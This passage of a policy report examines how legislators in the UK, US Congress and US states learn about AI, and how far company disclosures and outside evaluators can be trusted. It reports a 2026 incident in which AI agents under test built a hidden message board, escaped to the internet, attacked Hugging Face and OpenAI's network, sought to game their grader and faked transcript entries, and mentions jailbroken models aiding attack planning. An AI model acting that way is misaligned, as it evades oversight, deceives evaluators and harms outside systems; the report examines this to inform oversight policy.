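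The UK committee that had criticized the existing law published its own proposals on September 14, 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes banning some uses of AI outright, with a public consultation on the detail of the bans, and creating a single regulator that can set codes of practice and punish violations. Mondaq adds that these codes would be mandatory and that developers would have to submit new powerful models to the AI Security Institute for testing. The institute would therefore gain legal powers, but the new regulator would impose sanctions.

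Some of the proposed bans, such as those on subliminal techniques and on inferring people's emotions, concern recognizable uses, and a consultation could help identify exceptions, perhaps including cars that detect when their drivers are getting drowsy. The committee would also prohibit the development of very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control. The effect of that ban would depend almost entirely on the measure and threshold used to define such AI. It could stop training runs that are under way now or affect nothing for years. If ministers write the definition after the bill has passed, members of Parliament will have voted for a prohibition without knowing what it prohibits, unless they also require ministers to bring the definition back for a vote.

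## How does technical knowledge reach lawmakers, and does it change what they do?

Members of Parliament who vote on a ban on superintelligence, or on who may define it, need some idea of how people measure AI and where the measures fail, but they have little time to learn this. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that British MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that congressional staff in Washington come to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI." The draft law on frontier models that two members of Congress released in June 2026 ran to nearly 270 pages.

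Legislators can learn about AI through several channels, which suit different kinds of knowledge:

| Channel | What it carries well | What it carries badly |
|---|---|---|
| Personal briefing | Basic concepts; answers to questions a legislator wouldn't ask in public | The views of people who disagree with the briefer |
| Public hearing | Statements on the record, sometimes under oath; refusals to answer | Long explanations |
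| Closed roundtable or classified briefing | Secrets and frank talk | Claims that outsiders can check |
| Live demonstration | A vivid sense of what a system can do | How often it happens, and what rule would help |
| Expert staff and fellows | Advice on a draft, line by line | Knowledge that stays after they leave |
| Parliamentary research office | Assessments that all parties can use | Quick answers, unless it is set up for them |
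| Lobbying | Engineering facts and costs that only companies know | Facts that hurt the client |

### ControlAI in the UK Parliament

The best-documented attempt to teach legislators about AI comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About 42% of the parliamentarians were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group had no contacts in Parliament when it began, so it wrote to people without an introduction and kept following up.

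Her account of the first 70 or so meetings is a rare record of what legislators knew about AI. Around 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks like drafting a speech. Many were surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. One told her that if a company were developing something unacceptably risky, its board would stop it. The parliamentarians valued the chance to ask "silly questions." Several said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

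At each briefing the group asked lawmakers to support a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. About one in three of the lawmakers in the early meetings signed, although staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction." By February 2026 the statement had over 100 supporters. García Martínez says the first ten were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself as supporters introduced their colleagues.

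An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, gives figures up to May 5, 2026. By then the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster. Of the politicians who met the group and had not already backed the statement, about 48.5% did so afterwards. Even if all of the group's 160 or so meetings had been first meetings, that rate would account for only about 80 signatures, so around 45 people must have signed without being persuaded at a meeting. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. The rest may have followed colleagues, which fits García Martínez's account but also means that the number of signatures doesn't measure what politicians learned from the briefings.

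All these figures come from ControlAI or from people close to it. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff helped found. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 125 would have called for binding regulation anyway. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more worried than those who ignore the email, and García Martínez points out that deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress were raising interest during the same months.

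A signature is also weak evidence of understanding. The statement opens with what some eminent people have said and ends with a request that the government keep a promise, and a parliamentarian could agree with both without knowing what a training run is. Some supporters' later actions are better evidence. MPs asked about extinction risk in committee, and in January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which superintelligence came up, one of them on an international moratorium. A peer who speaks in a debate has to explain the issue and answer objections, though she may still be repeating a briefing.

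lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, needed about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, won 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI recruited quickly by these standards, especially for such an unfamiliar subject. But the campaigns asked for different commitments, and recruiting quickly isn't the same as changing the law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, also on the list, ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI had not changed a statute by May 2026.

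On March 18, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency." Such an emergency would require a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes, including the development of superintelligence.

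Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill would allow orders only after an incident, while the British amendment would let a minister act on a reasonable likelihood of harm. The amendment could therefore prevent a disaster, but it would also leave more room for a minister to be wrong. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza's assessment appeared in May.

### Leaving out the detail and putting it back

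García Martínez advises against filling a first pitch with technical detail. A complicated argument may persuade parliamentarians during the meeting, but they will soon forget it, and they will be reluctant to speak publicly about something they can't repeat. The group therefore uses lines such as "AI is grown, not built," followed by a plain explanation of how developers train a model. It avoids terms like "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

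Researchers with less of a cause to promote have reached similar conclusions. For Evidence Week 2026, an event in Parliament that brings legislators and scientists together, a team from Oxford spent months preparing a pitch of less than five minutes on the UK's access to frontier AI. Wymes (2026), in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, recalls that few conversations followed the script. Some visitors already knew a lot about AI infrastructure, while others were new to the concepts. Several researchers were on hand, so the team could adjust the level of detail for each visitor.

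Keeping it simple is good advice for a first meeting, as long as someone supplies the detail at the drafting stage. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through to say that he or she could "go home very aware and still not know what to do." The parliamentarian might sponsor an amendment, but then somebody has to define an emergency. With NC12, the group that had given the simple pitch also helped with the definition. A legislator who has heard only the pitch can't check a draft like that, so she has to trust the people who wrote it, even if their work is good.

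García Martínez compares compromise to building, where you protect the load-bearing walls but don't lose the permit over a windowsill. That makes sense if a campaigner can tell which details are essential. In California's SB 1047, the choice between "any" and "all" looked minor, but the shutdown requirement depended on it. She also thinks that, past some point, spending months on a fine detail achieves much less than talking to people with power. This is probably true when legislators haven't heard of the problem, but much less so once they have a bill in front of them.

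### Congress behind closed doors and in public

Members of Congress heard a lot about AI in 2026, mostly in settings better suited to warnings than to drafting legislation. In April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a public roundtable with executives, academics and policy experts. AP reported questions about federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, models that might refuse military orders on moral grounds, energy use, and how a district could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. The session covered too many subjects for anyone to explore one in depth.

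The House Homeland Security Committee heard about more specific dangers the same month. According to an Axios story relayed by A News, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff in separate classified sessions on their new models and the implications for cybersecurity. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from general release because it could exploit security flaws. In another session, members watched a demonstration of how jailbroken models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, said afterward that what he had seen from "just a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary, and that "guardrails need to be attached."

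A British parliamentary staffer once told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones." People who think so are unlikely to read a paper about loss of control, but they might change their minds after a demonstration like this, in which a model explains how to build a bomb. They still wouldn't know how much the answer added to what a determined person could find elsewhere, how often the jailbreak worked, or whether a law could prevent it.

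On September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders convened an hour-long private briefing after an OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face had alarmed Congress. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the breach. No AI company was due to speak. Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, took part, according to NBC News reporting cited in HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Because the briefing was not a formal hearing, nobody kept a transcript or testified under oath. Afterward, Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress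 To Act*.

The briefing is hard to connect to anything Congress did next. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But Sanders had announced the ban at a rally-like assembly the day before the briefing (KPCW, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). Bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee were also already under way, and OpenAI was the company that supported them most (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). On September 29, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Johnson had said that companies should police safety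 and that hasty regulation would lose the race with China. An hour with Hinton would not necessarily change that view, because it is mostly about China and what governments are good at.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to private sessions in general. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine "AI Insight Forums" where technology executives and others spoke to senators. The public and press could not watch, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. The forums led to a report that emphasized new funding for AI and included little about guardrails, and many AI bills stalled. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because the press and the public didn't learn enough about the proposals to push for them. They may be right, but public sessions haven't done noticeably better. No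 law came from the open House hearing where Hickok testified in March 2023, or from the livestreamed panel of American and Chinese researchers that Sanders held in April 2026, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

Private sessions let legislators admit ignorance and let companies discuss security flaws without helping attackers. They are less suited to claims that will shape a law, because rivals and researchers can correct those claims only if they hear them.

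On October 5, 2026, officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council about AI risks. Council Speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena went out, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Menin asked about legal liability and the chance of a cataclysm, and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify that risk. The council learned little about how the models work, but it established on the record that the developers had no estimate of the risk, which is useful to anyone drafting a rule that would require one.

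In November some House members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which was meant to be more regular than the sessions earlier in the year. It started with 26 members, seven of them Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest and has no power to pass or amend bills. This one plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members quickly after a safety incident, and to help members who don't sit on the relevant committees contribute to legislation. Its co-chairs are George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, who also co-wrote the kill switch bill. The caucus is too new to have results, but its plan addresses a weakness of the earlier sessions, which mostly ended without anyone responsible for the next step.

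### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own staff for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Committee leaders asked for studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, half of them from each party, had to approve the work. Ten outside experts advised the board. At its peak the office had nearly 150 scientists on its staff (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). Over 23 years it produced about 750 reports on subjects from medicine to weapons, usually 100 to 300 pages long.

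In 1995 the new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich cut the office's budget to zero. The office had cost about $22 million a year, or roughly $45 million in today's money. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, wrote at the time that it was small and "got lost in the dust" of a rush to shrink government. Thirty years later, he thought its highly visible work on President Reagan's missile defense program had also made it a target. Some Republicans defended the office, including Senator Charles Grassley, who sat on its board and warned that without an unbiased source Congress would have to rely on organizations with a stake in the outcome.

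Admirers of the Office of Technology Assessment mostly cite the number of reports it produced and praise from people who used them, but neither shows that a report changed a vote. The missile defense episode suggests that its work mattered enough to annoy people. The reports were also slow and served committee leaders better than ordinary members. Representative Mark Takano has repeatedly introduced a bill that would revive the agency and make it work faster, according to his office's summary, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

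Part of the job has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. By September 2025 the team had published nearly 40 technology assessments and a number of short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. It has no bipartisan board of legislators to protect it, and its budget depends on the GAO's, which House Republicans proposed to cut by 49% in 2025. The head of the GAO warned that losing 63% of its staff would force the agency to stop all technical assistance and cut back its investment in science and technology.

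The law that created the OTA is still in force, so Congress only has to fund the office to restart it. In May 2019 a House committee approved $6 million for this (Behrens 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*), but the Senate took the money out. Takano's bill had 51 co-sponsors in that Congress, one of them a Republican, then 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again. Zach Graves, who has argued for a revived office, now estimates that an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year.

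The newest proposals come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from July 2026, would make the GAO's team permanent by law. A companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor to direct members' questions to the right experts and do extra research when no existing office covers the subject. The commission was still seeking sponsors in Congress for both. The drafts respond to a problem in biotechnology policy, but an office like this could also help members with basic questions about AI, such as what a FLOP is.

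Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office published a study of generative AI for the German parliament about six months after ChatGPT came out. That is quick for a parliamentary study, and it suggests that a permanent office with staff already in place can respond quickly to a new technology.

### Fellows and lobbyists

Private organizations pay for some of the technical expertise that Washington lacks. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging technology experts in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank runs a fellowship to train conservative staff who already work in government. It also helps run a network for more senior officials that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

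Unlike a visiting professor, a fellow is there when another office sends over a new draft at short notice, and can point out that a definition is so broad it covers every spreadsheet or so narrow it covers no model. Critics complain that such programs too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships are good on balance, particularly when they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself." One reason is that companies can offer salaries and stock that Congress couldn't match. Another, in his view, is that voters think Congress already has too many staff.

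Companies also bring their knowledge to legislators directly. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. These totals cover every subject, not just AI. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024.

In the UK, lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures to count at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its DeepMind lab had more meetings than all non-industry groups combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across the whole government. They note that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But ControlAI's limited access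 to ministers matters because ministers introduce most of the bills that become law, and most of the 125 signatories it gathered were backbenchers and peers.

Lobbyists are often right about the technology. The California Chamber of Commerce was right about downloaded models, and legislators improved SB 1047 by listening to it. Nvidia presumably knows more than anyone in Congress about what its chips can do, although its revenue depends on the rules for selling them. ControlAI is lobbying too, in its case for a prohibition. Legislators who refuse to meet lobbyists lose information. Kosar wants someone on the legislature's side who can help members "understand what they're not being told."

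### What state committees took from their experts

Many American states have set up committees or task forces to study AI, hear experts and publish a report before the legislature acts, a channel that Congress mostly lacks. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states and analyzed the 18 available reports.

The researchers first scored how thoroughly each of the 18 reports treated AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a real discussion. Each area could therefore score up to 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks. Health scored 23 and 17, and no report mentioned any risk in agriculture. They then compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of over 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents.

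| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

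Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the research documents were chosen for cataloging risks and the committees had other topics to cover. A state might also leave weapons to the federal government. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, before AI models had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, and committees would probably write differently now. Still, none of the 18 mentioned that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, although researchers had been publishing on this for years.

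The choice of speakers may have contributed. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. But the recommendations were often vague regardless of who spoke. Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law without saying which laws, and another report simply recommended protections against "misuse of AI." Connecticut's group heard more than 20 speakers over seven meetings and recommended a permanent advisory committee. A committee can learn a lot from expert testimony and still have no threshold or definition to put in a bill.

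The paper cites earlier research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, but states that already wanted such laws may also have been more likely to set up committees.

### Experiments on officials

Experiments can separate the two explanations, and the best-known one suggests that evidence does sometimes change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In the second, a randomly chosen group of mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers are a cheap way to collect more tax. This made their municipalities 10 percentage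 points more likely to use the letters.

That is a large effect for a short presentation, but the conditions were favorable. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to understand, and bring in money, and a mayor can introduce them without winning a vote against organized opponents. Few frontier AI policies are like that. A member of Congress who becomes convinced that a compute threshold is out of date can't change it alone, and the research doesn't show what number should replace it. The closest equivalents in AI might be small administrative decisions, such as a state agency's choice of a standard form for reporting incidents.

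Officials can also misread evidence they accept. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at development-bank workshops. Participants estimated a program's effect, saw results from an evaluation, and estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Officials like these might prefer a large study to a small one, as the Brazilian mayors did, and still trust an uncertain estimate too much. A briefer who reports that a model succeeded in 30% of simulated cyberattacks should therefore explain how far off the figure could be, even if that makes the message harder to remember.

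In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. Both kinds drew about the same engagement, measured by actions such as following the links. This supports García Martínez's advice on first pitches, although clicking on a link is a much smaller step than writing a law.

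Nobody has published a comparable trial of whether a briefing improves the AI laws that legislators write. The new caucus or a group like ControlAI could run one cheaply, since neither can brief every office at once. They could choose at random which offices to brief first, then compare how well briefed and waiting offices can explain what a bill covers, which definitions they question, and which amendments they propose.

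## Whom can policymakers rely on when experts disagree or have a stake?

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. They can watch a model during training, read its written reasoning and use versions that the public never sees. Many of them also own shares in their employer. A legislator can't check most of what they tell her in a briefing or a lobbying visit. Outside experts may have less to gain, but they mostly rely on what the companies publish. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public waited five weeks for a detailed account, and OpenAI's reply to members of Congress left out the logs they had asked for.

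### What OpenAI disclosed

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, announcing on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is a running copy of a model that works on a task with software tools.) OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so the next day. According to Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI first said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had been taking a hacking test with lowered safeguards, and had targeted Hugging Face's database for secret information they could use in the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions two days later, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

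The report came out on August 26, along with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It gave a fuller account, starting on May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. Agents that should have been working alone began using the store as a message board, and by May 26 one of them had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board. The repairs happened to erase it, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had built a new one and were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. By then agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

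The Next Web reported in August that the companies had disclosed every incident of this kind themselves and that no regulator had caught one. But outsiders found some of them. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, and on September 11 researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked the RubyGems software repository in May, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026).

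### What Congress asked for

On August 3, the Republican chairman of a cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat made the first request, asking OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, 29 House members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company to publish the logs and answer 23 questions by August 24. In their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), they asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, how the company had classified the models under its own safety policy, and, last, what OpenAI still didn't know. The same day, 23 members wrote to Anthropic about similar incidents, and 19 asked Speaker Johnson to schedule hearings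 with both chief executives, MeriTalk reports.

OpenAI replied on August 31, mostly by pointing to material that was already public, and did not release the logs. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters still open, including the first three above. He was also dissatisfied with Anthropic's answer (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). According to IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions of his own and planned a subcommittee investigation.

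The logs record working methods for breaking into real systems, which is a decent argument against publishing them in full. That argument doesn't apply to a count of incidents or the date of a safety classification. A company can ignore a letter from members of Congress, but a committee can subpoena documents, and a state that sues can demand them from the other side. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may obtain more information than the letters did.

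### What six days inside OpenAI added

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do without human help, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might not be trustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

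They also found a different motive for the attack than OpenAI's first account gave. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Some researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments.

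The motive matters for policy. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, companies could respond by hiding the answers better. But an agent that tries to alter the record to influence how its work looks to the grader is a problem for any law that relies on a company's logs.

The investigation had narrow limits, most of which OpenAI set or agreed to. It covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster later in July. The seven agreed questions did not include whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public and allowed only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, although the private version had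 over a hundred. The transcripts were too many and too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. He was right that the scope was limited, but within it the evidence was better than he implied. The original plan was for two days of access, and OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators listed the gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then tried to trace 100 random messages from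 the board to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity.

More troubling, Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls on drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but anyone who needs a company's permission to return will feel the same pressure, however honest they are.

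### Government institutes that test models

A government could remove that pressure by giving its own testers a legal right of access. Of the three best-known testing bodies, only the EU's has that right.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A small team inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology | More than 125 in 2025, covering the whole AI Act |
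| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it, including source code |
| Powers over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can order corrections and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The British institute has disclosed unwelcome findings despite its weak powers. According to the letter from Casar and his colleagues, it revealed on August 4 that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its tests, both involving real outside accounts and services. The disclosure embarrassed OpenAI and probably the institute too. A developer that disliked such findings could give the institute less access next time, which is one reason to make testing compulsory, as the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed.

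The AI Office, by contrast, can demand almost anything but needs people who know what to ask for. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the European Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight. The office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 experts, whom the Commission selects and who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert," and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate the model. Other legislatures might copy the alert, because it lets scientists formally raise a concern before officials have decided to act.

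These institutions share a small pool of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and one of its newest recruits came from Anthropic's safety team. Paul Christiano was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also leads the research center that METR grew out of, and by November 2026 he sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, according to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He is married to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Critics also fault some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has heavily funded AI safety, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble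 for trusted AI cops* (2026).

None of this shows that anyone has slanted a finding. Ties to the companies might make an evaluator too lenient, and ties to a movement that fears AI might make her too alarmed, but there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Money alone won't quickly expand the pool of evaluators. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months and has still struggled to hire enough researchers.

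### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic began in October with a team from METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

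OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR's own proposal |
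| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes |

Apollo has published the most detail about what it can say. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

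*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the deal falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each group. Different terms do make the groups' findings harder to compare, because if one group finds no problems, readers will have to work out whether OpenAI gave it the access needed to find them.

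Redactions can matter even when outside researchers get generous access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so hardly anyone outside can judge how convincing it was. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could hand others a roadmap for going faster. That risk is a serious reason to keep the evidence from rival companies, but a government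 body that can keep secrets could still read it.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. Their reports are also usually confidential, whereas METR publishes its reports. The comparison obscures a security risk of outside access, since every evaluator who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

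### METR's proposal

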